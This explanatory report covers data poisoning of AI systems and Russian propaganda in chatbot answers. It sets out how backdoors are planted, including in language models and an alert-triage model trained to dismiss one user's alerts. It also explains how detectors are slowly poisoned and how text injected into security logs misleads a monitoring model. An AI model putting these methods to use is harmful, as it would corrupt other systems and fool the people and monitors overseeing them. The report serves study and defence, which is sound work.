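The first two audits asked different questions and scored the answers differently. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, and another third assumed the false claim was true. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions and counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda, because both teams chose questions about known falsehoods.

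In Maristany de las Casas's audit, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. The overall rate was 18%, but only two links led to Pravda, so a company that blocked that network alone would have removed very few of these citations. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that in a July 2026 study by the think tank Demos, about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, another Russian propaganda outlet.

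In a later NewsGuard audit, chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. According to a report by Mezha, McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard attributed the rise to chatbots using live search results to answer some questions they had once declined.

### Seeding or a shortage of good sources

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot asked whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia may find only pages that make the claim, because no serious newspaper has covered that exact story. In their audit, none of the 96 answers to questions about well-known falsehoods cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from the 320 answers to narrower questions, and only four of those answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

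This is good evidence against the idea that models have absorbed so much propaganda that it appears in their answers on any subject. It is weaker evidence against the idea that pages are being planted for chatbots to find through search. A flood of pages should have most effect where few other pages compete with it, so both explanations predict citations on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues answer that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure ones. But copying everything takes little effort and also fills the voids. Riddle also considers their findings compatible with NewsGuard's.

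The citations also do not account for all the false answers. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, while Google's Gemini never cited Pravda but gave about 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. Gemini may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think it is unlikely that the claims were made up, because different chatbots gave similar false answers, but they do not rule it out.

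Later tests fit the view that thin coverage makes chatbots vulnerable. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), two models gave 128 answers each and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of them. That is close to a worst case, because GDI, which studies disinformation, tested topics where it had found a data void. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did well on 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, although some of the AI summaries above search results did worse.

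Data voids can grow without help from propagandists. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined state-funded news in a large collection of English web pages used to train models. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state-funded news pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The sharpest recent rise came when independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages. State media made up only 0.19% of the collection in 2025, so the effect should be strongest on subjects that few other sources cover.

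Researchers could separate the explanations by changing what the chatbot can read. They could first ask the same questions with web search switched off. A chatbot that still gives the details of a Pravda story probably learned them in training. They could then turn search on but remove Pravda pages from the results. If the false answers continued because other sites carried the same story, the Pravda pages would be adding little. If the chatbot instead began to answer that it could find no evidence, the Pravda pages would have been causing the false answers. Researchers could also repeat the questions after a reliable outlet covers the topic. Pravda citations should then become rarer if a data void was the cause.

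Outsiders can run these tests on an openly available model with their own search index, since they cannot edit the search results of a commercial chatbot. To test the effect of training data, they could compare two models that differ only in whether that data included Pravda pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out the Pravda network, and that model could serve as one of the two.

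Waight, Yang and colleagues did similar work on Chinese state media in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found text matching state media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training collection, and showed that commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from that text. They then gave an open model extra training on as few as 6,400 state-media documents. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The Pravda audits contain no comparable experiment. Such an experiment could show that the pages had an effect, but proving intent would still require documents or testimony from the people who run the network.

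### Is misinformation a cyber threat?

Those who call misinformation a cyber threat argue that its targets and effects are similar to those of hacking. A fund that traded on the false tariff headline could lose money just as one that traded on the hijacked AP message could. Either fund's staff would have to find out which decisions used the false data and reverse what they could. Governments also run both hacking and propaganda campaigns against the same countries. The trade publication ExecutiveGov discusses the Pravda network alongside data poisoning of military AI, and the NSA and its partners count deliberate falsehoods in training data as poisoning.

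The main objection to treating false public information as a security problem is that it can spread without a break-in. Passwords and software updates might have protected AP's account, but they could not have stopped a trader from believing the tariff headline. Security staff are no better able than anyone else to judge whether a claim about trade policy or a war is true.

Calling a statement an attack also encourages people to suppress it. An agency that treated every post about a tariff pause as hostile on April 7, 2025, would have suppressed speculation that turned out to be largely right two days later. Lists of suspect publishers raise similar disputes. Li and colleagues, for example, used a classification that puts Al Jazeera and Voice of America in the same state-controlled category as Russian state media. Alyukov and colleagues add that alarm about disinformation can reduce trust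 in accurate news and increase support for repressive policies. They also write that the people running Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

It makes more sense to use "cyberattack" only for cases like the AP hijacking, in which someone gained unauthorised access, and to treat other false statements as a risk to data integrity. A company can then keep Pravda pages out of its assistant's search results because they are unreliable, without deciding whether their publisher has attacked anyone. To guard against both lies and honest reporting mistakes, it can also require a program to check information against a second source that did not copy the first before making a large purchase.

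## How false training examples change what a model learns

A simple spam filter that counts words shows, in a few lines of arithmetic, how poisoned training data changes what a model learns.

### Poisoning a spam filter

Suppose the word "refinance" appears in 80 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones in a filter's training data. The filter gives any new message with that word an 80% chance of being spam:

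80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

An attacker who wants to advertise loans gets 60 more messages into the training data, all containing the word and all labelled legitimate. When the filter next learns from its data, the figure falls to 50%:

80 / (80 + 20 + 60) = 50%

If the company blocks messages that score 70% or more, the advertisements now reach its staff. The filter's code is unchanged and its arithmetic is correct, so an engineer looking for a software fault would find none.

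Someone who can edit the existing data can instead relabel 30 of the 80 spam messages as legitimate, which makes the counts 50 and 50 and also gives 50%. Deleting 60 spam messages has the same effect, leaving 20 of each kind. Researchers know less about deletion. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers and found that almost all the attacks insert or replace text.

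Each added message has less effect than the one before. The first 60 lower the figure from 80% to 50%, but lowering it to 20% takes another 240. Clean data also dilutes the poisoned messages. If the word had appeared in 8,000 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones, the attacker would need 6,000 messages to reach 50%, though they could spread them over many rounds of retraining.

### The formula for a poisoning attack

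The attacker chooses the poison knowing that the defender will then pick the parameters that minimise the model's error on the combined data. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise G(θ*) over every P in A,

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| D | The clean training data | The original 100 messages |
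| P | The poison | The 60 added messages |
| A | Every set of poison the attacker is able to supply | Any 60 messages containing the word, with either label |
| D ∪ P | The combined data on which the defender trains | All 160 messages |
| θ | The model's parameters | The probability that a message with the word is spam |
| L | The loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse | A penalty for each message, added up |
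| θ* | The parameters that training arrives at | 0.5 |
| G | A score for how well the result serves the attacker | The loss on the original 100 messages |

A common loss function adds −ln θ for each spam message and −ln(1 − θ) for each legitimate one, so a confident wrong answer adds the most. On the original 100 messages, the total loss is lowest, at 50.0, when θ is 0.8, the same value the filter got by counting. After the attack, training sets θ to 0.5, and the loss on those 100 messages rises to 69.3. If the attacker had labelled the 60 extra messages as spam, θ would have become 0.875 and the loss would have risen only to 52.3. Labelling them legitimate therefore does more general damage.

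*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) uses the same loss for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features of an input and turns the total into a probability. Its attacker also tries to maximise the loss on clean data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, describes an attacker who instead wants one specific error and looks for poisoned examples that produce it while keeping the loss on everything else low.

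### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Calculating θ* for the spam filter takes a single division, but in most models, each change to the poisoned data means solving the defender's training problem again. Costa and colleagues avoided this repeated training by replacing the training problem with an equation that the problem's unique optimal solution must satisfy. They still found it difficult to prove that any given attack was the worst possible.

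In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the whole training run of a small linear model as one optimisation problem. Their datasets had 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 examples, with a one-hour time limit, they could prove they had found the most damaging set of label changes only when the attacker changed five or fewer labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

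The effect of poisoned examples is harder to predict in neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. Their final parameters depend on random starting values and the random order of the training examples. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *MetaPoison* that the attacker knows neither. An exact calculation would also have to trace the effect of every poisoned image through the whole training run, about 100,000 steps in their setting.

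Huang and colleagues looked only two training steps ahead and averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training. This approximation still fooled networks that a victim trained from scratch, including some on a commercial Google service whose workings they could not see. The difficulty of solving the problem exactly therefore gives a defender little protection, because an attacker needs only some poison that works. A defender who wants a guarantee has to know the worst that any poison could do.

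### Flipped labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not their content. They must therefore control some of the labelling, like a contractor who marks invoices "genuine" or "fraudulent".

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained several classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, changed some of the labels at random, and tested the results on 2,000 clean images. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83%, which meant 141 more errors. The accuracy of a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, fell only from 94.75% to 94%. Random changes may understate the danger, because an attacker can choose the labels that do the most harm. Cinà and colleagues cite a proof that finding the most harmful set of labels to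 change is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, but attackers can use faster methods that come close.

A victim with clean test data would notice the drop in accuracy, but might blame careless labelling. If a company took its test data from the same poisoned collection and a fifth of the test labels were wrong, even a perfect model would score only 80%.

### Damage from a single crafted example

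An attacker who controls an example's content as well as its label can do more damage than one who controls only the label. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a type of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The boundary's position depends only on examples near it or on the wrong side of it, so one badly placed example can move it a long way.

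Biggio and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 images to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They took an image of a 7, labelled it as a 1, and then repeatedly adjusted its pixels in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. In the runs they illustrated, adding one such image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The mislabelled image did less harm before they adjusted it.

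"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" assumes that the attacker knows the learning method and all the training data. The paper calls full knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but suggests that an attacker could use similar data instead. The small training set also helped the attack, because one image was about 1% of it.

The victim would probably notice an error rate several times higher than usual and might withdraw the model, which is the goal of an attacker who wants it out of service. It is less clear that this works on large neural networks. Cinà and colleagues found that the attacks demonstrated on such networks required altering a large share of the training data, which few outsiders could do.

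### An error on one chosen input

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model wrong about one particular input. Suppose a dishonest supplier plans to send the factory a fraudulent invoice next month. If an accomplice in the factory's data team adds a copy of the invoice to the fraud detector's training data now, labelled "genuine", a model flexible enough to memorise its examples will probably pass the invoice when it arrives.

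This attacker may need to control only one label, but has to know the input in advance. Cinà and colleagues warn that an attack built for particular inputs is not expected to work on others, even in the same class. If the supplier changes the invoice much, the attack may fail.

The factory would see almost no change in measured accuracy. Even if the target were one of 10,000 test invoices, one extra error would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

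### Backdoors

A backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger, so the attacker does not have to choose the inputs in advance. A rare trigger also needs few poisoned examples. In the spam filter, the attacker could invent a word and put it in ten harmless messages labelled legitimate. No spam message contains the word, so the filter's figure for it is 0%, whether the training data holds a thousand other messages or a million. This lack of competing examples may help explain why researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

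In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated backdoors in neural networks that recognise images. They assumed a company pays an outside firm to train its model, so the attacker controls the data, the labels and the training itself. In one experiment, they copied images of handwritten digits, put a bright mark in the corner of each copy, labelled it as the next digit up and added it to the training data. The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the false examples, but it gave the attacker's chosen label for more than 99% of images with the mark.

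They then trained a network to recognise American road signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. It misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. When they retrained part of the network on clean images of Swedish signs, it recognised 74.9% of signs without the sticker but only 61.6% of signs with it. A company that downloads a model and adapts it can therefore inherit a backdoor even if its own data is clean.

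An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only part of the training data, without controlling the training process. Khan and Abusaqer did this by putting a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelling them all as 0. They then put the square on test images of other digits and counted how many the model classified as 0. This gave them the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. The table shows their results for logistic regression.

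| Poison in the training data | Accuracy on clean test images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.05% | Not applicable |
| Wrong labels on 20% of images | 83.00% | Not applicable |
| Backdoor in 5% of images | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| Backdoor in 20% of images | 89.80% | 98.84% |

Logistic regression learns a weight for each pixel. The corner is dark in ordinary digits, so training can give the corner pixels large weights in favour of 0 with almost no effect on other images. More complex models are not necessarily safer. The random forest that had resisted random label flips classified every test image with the square as 0, even when only 5% of its training images contained the backdoor.

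Fendley and colleagues describe newer attacks on language models in which the trigger is a subject or date that occurs naturally in text. Ordinary users can set off the backdoor without the attacker's help, so these attacks are an exception to NIST's rule that a backdoor attacker must control later inputs. Other researchers have used a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, which a reader is less likely to notice than a strange word.

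### Why ordinary test data does not reveal a backdoor

If q is the share of test inputs with the trigger, a the accuracy on inputs without it, and b the accuracy on inputs with it, then

measured accuracy = (1 − q)a + qb

When no test input contains the trigger, q is zero and b disappears from the formula. The model could be wrong about every triggered input and the score would be the same. If 2 invoices in a test set of 1,000 happen to contain the trigger, the backdoor can lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. A larger test set of the same kind measures the value of a more precisely but still gives almost no information about b.

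Khan and Abusaqer could measure the attack success rate because they had chosen the trigger themselves. A defender does not know which trigger to add to the test inputs, and there are too many possible words, marks and writing styles to try them all. Defenders therefore also look for signs of a backdoor in the training data and inside the model.

A backdoor can still slightly reduce a model's performance on clean inputs. Fendley and colleagues report that poisoning more of the data usually lowers this performance by about 1 to 2%. The drop in a single class can be larger than the average drop. In one of Gu and colleagues' road-sign networks, overall accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A victim would recognise such a drop only by comparing the model with one that has no backdoor, which a company that outsources its training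 may not have.

### Clean-label attacks

A reviewer who looked through the poisoned road-sign data would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label attacks avoid such obvious mistakes because an honest reviewer labels the attacker's examples correctly.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how altering training pictures made a network mistake a chosen picture of a fish for a dog, or a dog for a fish. The network converted each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers that described its features, and its last layer used those numbers to separate dogs from fish. The researchers altered a dog picture so slightly that a reviewer would still label it "dog", but its list of numbers became almost the same as that of the chosen fish. To fit that label, training moved the boundary between the classes, which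 put the fish on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, and it succeeded with one poisoned picture in every trial. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The victim retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poisoned one. They acknowledged that this success rate would not hold in general.

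When the researchers retrained all the layers of another network, a single poisoned picture failed because the earlier layers learned to give it and the target different lists of numbers. The researchers then used 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and got the network to classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. The attacker did not need to see the training data but did need to know the model and its parameters. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) relaxed that requirement with poisoned pictures designed to work on networks the attacker cannot inspect.

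Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels. In one case that Fendley and colleagues cite, a backdoor with false labels reached 90% success with poison in 0.145% of the training data (145 examples in a set of 100,000), while the clean-label version needed 1.5% (1,500 examples). But clean-label attacks avoid many defences, because several of them look for examples whose content and label do not match. Only 15 of the 65 papers in the review dealt with clean-label attacks, so there is less evidence about them than about attacks with false labels.

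The attack on the spam filter can also use clean labels. The attacker could send the company's staff 60 harmless messages about refinancing, which any reader would label legitimate. Checking the labels would not expose the attack, but the company might notice that 60 messages containing the same word had come from one sender.

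## Corrupting AI systems that detect cyberattacks

Spam filters and malware detectors have to learn from spam and malware, which attackers write. Their makers therefore cannot keep attackers' examples out of the training data, although a company that trains a fraud detector can try to. Many of these tools also retrain regularly to keep up with new attacks and changes in normal activity, which gives attackers repeated chances to influence them. Language models that help security staff have a further weakness because they read logs, which contain some text that attackers chose to send.

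### Raising an alarm limit step by step

Suppose the factory records how many megabytes one of its servers sends out each minute. An anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when activity looks unusual, keeps the last 100 values it has accepted. Each is 100 megabytes, and the detector accepts anything up to 20 megabytes above their average, so the limit is 120. An intruder wants to copy files out, but this would raise the traffic to 140 megabytes a minute and set off the alarm.

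The intruder therefore starts with only 20 extra megabytes. The detector accepts the value of 120 and drops an old value of 100, which raises the average by (120 − 100)/100 = 0.2. The limit is now 120.2, so the intruder can send 120.2 in the next minute. If every new value sits exactly at the limit, then after k values the limit is

100 + 20 × 1.01ᵏ

| Values the intruder has added | Alarm limit |
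|---|---|
| 0 | 120.0 |
| 10 | 122.1 |
| 35 | 128.3 |
| 70 | 140.1 |
| 100 | 154.1 |

After 70 minutes the intruder can copy files at the speed they wanted without having set off the alarm. Once they have added 100 values, the detector begins to drop the intruder's own early values instead of the original ones. The limit keeps rising, now by about 0.4 with each new value. Researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in slowly heated water.

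The attack is much weaker if the intruder controls only some of the data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a mathematical study of detectors that compare new data with an average, treats full and partial control separately. Suppose the factory's detector pools values from several similar servers, and the intruder supplies a share f of them. Even if all the intruder's values sit at the limit, the others stay at 100, and the limit can never rise above

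100 + 20/(1 − f)

An intruder who controls one server in ten can raise the limit only to about 122, and one who controls half of the servers can bring it close to 140 but not past it.

The factory could also retrain less often. If the detector recalculated its limit only after every 100 values, the limit would be 140 after 100 values, instead of 154. A longer delay helps more if staff use the time to look for intrusions and discard the data from any period in which they find one. However, the detector would adapt more slowly to legitimate changes, such as a new backup schedule, and raise more false alarms in the meantime.

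A fixed reference set addresses the slow drift more directly. The factory could store 100 values from a week it has checked carefully and raise an alarm whenever the current average exceeds the set's average by more than 10. In the example, this alarm would sound after 41 values, with the limit at 130. It would also sound when the business grew, so someone would have to decide from time to time whether to replace the reference set. An intruder who had been active during the checked week, or who could edit the stored values, would defeat it.

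### Slow poisoning of network monitors

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this kind of attack in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using traffic data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector learned the main patterns in how traffic on different links rose and fell together, and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic did not fit them. This is similar to the residual check in a power grid's software.

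The attacker in these experiments planned to flood a target with traffic along one route through the network. In the week before the attack, they added meaningless traffic to that route, adding more when it was already busy. The detector then learned that large swings on this route were normal. Without poisoning, it missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% more raised it to 24%.

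This attacker needed to see traffic only on the link where they added their own. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) also tested an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add to any of it. When this attacker added 10% more traffic, the detector missed 38% of their floods. The researchers called these powers unrealistic and included them to find the limits of the method.

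In the slow version, the detector retrained every week after discarding anything it had flagged. The attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week, and after three weeks had a 50% chance of going undetected. In their 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues tested slow attacks on simulated traffic, because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. They considered steady traffic an easy case for the detector, so its failure there is informative, but the result does not show how quickly the same attack would work on a real network.

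Their defence, also called Antidote, replaced the detector's measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the new model and that the change barely reduced accuracy when nobody was attacking. Medians work well as long as most of the data is genuine. If the factory's detector used the median of its 100 values instead of the average, the limit would stay at 120 until the intruder had supplied half of them. It would then fail abruptly, and the intruder could raise the limit to 140 with 51 values, compared with 70 for the average.

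Later studies extended the attack to other detectors. In *BEBP* (2018), poisoned examples near the boundary between normal and abnormal traffic moved that boundary a little at each retraining. After several rounds, the detectors were much worse at recognising intrusions. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who wants a detector to accept a false water level. The plant retrains the detector only on data that raised no alert, so each poisoned reading has to pass the current detector first.

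That requirement slows the attack and may sometimes stop it. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that poisoning could work against neural networks that monitor industrial equipment, but that they seemed to resist it better than detectors in other fields. One reason may be that such a network checks many related measurements together, so a false value in one has to stay consistent with the rest. All these experiments used detectors that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current products. However, a patient attacker can try the same attack on any detector that retrains on whatever data it has accepted.

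### Making a spam filter block legitimate email

An attacker can also poison a security tool so that it raises too many alarms. If a spam filter hides enough legitimate email, staff will turn it off and all the spam will get through. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

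*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), describes a stronger attack on SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The attacker sends spam that contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. The company correctly labels these messages as spam and trains the filter on them, so it learns to treat the words as signs of spam. This is a clean-label attack, so checking the labels would not reveal it.

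SpamBayes scores a word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. Suppose the training data contains 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "gasket" appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam. Its spam score is 0%. If the attacker adds 101 messages containing the word, it appears in about 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate email, and the score becomes

2 / (2 + 0.2) = 91%

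A word that appears in 1,000 of the legitimate messages would reach only 9%. The attack therefore works mainly through rarer words, such as product names and technical terms, which often mark a message as genuine business.

In the experiment, attack messages made up 1% of 10,000 training messages. The most effective practical version used the 90,000 most common words in online discussion groups, and it made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original email. A limit on message length would probably have stopped this version, though an attacker could spread the words over more messages.

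Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular message. A contractor, for example, could try to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. The researchers added 300 such messages to a collection of 5,000. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification of it changed in 60% of cases.

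Their best defence trained a small filter with and without each new message, then compared how many of 50 known messages the filter got wrong. This defence caught every message that used the broad word list and wrongly rejected none of the ordinary spam in the test. It could not recognise the messages aimed at a single bid, because they caused almost no extra errors on the known messages and the bid had not yet arrived. A buyer who expects a bid can guard against this attack more simply by asking suppliers to upload bids to a website or by telephoning any supplier who seems not to have replied.

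### Malware detectors and borrowed labels

Makers of malware detectors need labels for far more files than people can examine. Many researchers and companies take these labels from VirusTotal, where dozens of antivirus products scan each uploaded file. If enough products flag a file, they label it as malware in their training data. Anyone can upload a file, so an attacker can influence both the examples and, indirectly, their labels.

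ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE, records one apparent case from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The samples shared 74% to 98% of their code and had the same creation time. The researchers found that a program had generated them by altering a single original. Several antivirus vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run.

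MITRE lists this as a data poisoning incident. The record contains evidence that false samples entered a shared collection and received misleading labels, but no evidence that any detector became less accurate. It does not identify the uploader or the motive, so the uploads could have been an attack, an experiment or a test of the program that made the variants.

*Trust Under Siege*, by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, lists 15 earlier studies of poisoned malware classifiers, seven of which used correctly labelled, or "clean-label", examples. In one of these, from 2021, Severi and colleagues chose which features of a file to poison by using techniques that explain a model's decisions. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds an unusual combination of features, called the trigger, first to harmless programs and later to real malware.

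In a study published in 2026, Lan and colleagues made harmless Android apps look malicious by adding a small, inactive piece of known malware to each one, in a place that common classifiers ignore. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and antivirus products flagged all of them. On average, 13 of the 62 products flagged each app. The researchers also submitted 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without adding malware, and no product flagged any of them, so the added piece caused the detections. A classifier that trains on the modified apps is given features of harmless software labeled as malware.

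To avoid polluting VirusTotal further, the team simulated the next stage on its own computers, with about 33,000 apps in the training data. The table shows how much malware three classifiers detected when the researchers set them to flag only 0.1% of harmless apps.

| Classifier | No poison | 1% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 23.4% |
| Boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 71.8% |
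| Neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 7.9% |

Lan and colleagues overstate these results when they describe 1% as enough to put classifiers out of service. Only the neural network's performance fell much at that level, and the decision trees' performance fell by less than it normally varies between training runs. Supplying 20% of a large collection would take thousands of uploads, and someone would probably notice.

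The attack on a single app needed much less poisoned data. The researchers simulated five slightly different copies of TikTok labeled "malware", which made up 0.015% of the training data. When they allowed the classifiers to flag 1% of harmless apps, four of five combinations of classifier and features flagged the real TikTok in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. Overall accuracy barely changed. When they lowered the limit to 0.1%, five copies had no effect on the linear model or the decision trees. A competitor could use such an attack to damage a rival's sales, but it would not help malware escape detection.

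A filter that removed apps whose label differed from those of their nearest neighbours did not protect reliably, because the altered copies resembled one another and so each had neighbours with the same wrong label. A fixed reference set would work better for well-known software. If the vendor tested every new model on a few thousand popular apps that its staff had verified, it would discover before release that the model flagged TikTok. A small developer whose app was not in the set would get no such protection. Lan and colleagues also note that changing an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so a vendor could refuse to train on altered copies of apps whose original signatures it knows.

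Some malware classifiers work alongside a second model that detects files unlike the training data. This detector can reject the classifier's unreliable verdicts or choose files for the next round of training. An attacker then has to get past both models. But the detector also learns from data, so Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied attacks on the detector itself in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

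### A poisoned model for sorting alerts

A large organisation's security tools can produce thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless. Some security teams now use a language model to sort the alerts and pass only the suspicious ones to staff. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical team at a power company or similar organisation that runs such a model on its own computers. The team finds a fine-tuned version online that scores better on a security test and adopts it. The person who fine-tuned that version trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

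The researchers invented 1,000 simple alerts about suspicious programs, 850 of them harmless and 150 malicious, and added 100 malicious alerts about Alice with the label "benign". They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on this data and tested them on other malicious alerts about Alice.

| Training | Llama: overall accuracy | Llama: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen: overall accuracy | Qwen: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
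|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean alerts | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that poisoning created a reliable backdoor in a model that otherwise performed well. But their results could also mean that the poisoned models called every alert benign and the untrained Qwen model called every alert malicious. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7% and the untrained model scored 17.3%, which add up to 100%. The study does not report what share of other users' malicious alerts the poisoned models caught, so it cannot show that they missed only Alice's. Qwen also dismissed most of Alice's alerts after clean training, so poisoning explains only part of its failure.

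The imagined team's decision has a real weakness under either explanation. In the original 1,000 alerts, a model that dismissed everything would have been right 85% of the time, so a team that compares models only by overall accuracy could choose one that detects nothing. The team should separately measure how many malicious alerts each model catches. It can also repeat the same malicious alert with different user names, because the name alone should not change the verdict. That test would expose the backdoor for Alice if the list of names included hers, but it could miss a less obvious trigger.

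Human review helps only if it includes alerts the model has dismissed. Staff who see only the alerts the model passes on will never see one about Alice. If the team checks a random 2% of dismissed alerts and Alice sets off 50 of them, staff have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. An intruder who sets off only two or three would probably escape the check.

### Misleading text in security logs

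If a language model reads a system's logs, an outsider can mislead it without touching its training data. When someone connects to the factory's website, the server records the page address they request, the browser name they send and any user name they try. The visitor chooses all this text. A language model that later reads the log may treat some of it as an instruction, and exploiting this is called prompt injection. The attacker can put the misleading text in the same request as the attack itself, and the server will record both.

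*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, May 2026) tested this attack. The attacker can send traffic to a company's public services but has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to edit the logs afterwards. The attacker knows that the company uses a language model but not what instructions it has. The model classifies each log entry, writes a summary or recommends a response, but it cannot run commands or delete anything. The attacker succeeds if the model's output hides or plays down the attack.

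The researchers generated 200 artificial log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added one of four kinds of text to the malicious entries. They then gave all the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions and commands disguised as encoded data almost never worked. False claims that a member of the security team had approved the activity worked best when the model classified entries. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a reassuring verdict, worked best when the model wrote summaries.

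The next table gives the attack success rate for the strongest method in each of those two tasks and the average rate across all four methods and three tasks.

| Defence | Classification, false approval | Summary, imitated ending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Mark each field as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Mark fields and remove suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
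| Mark fields and allow only fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

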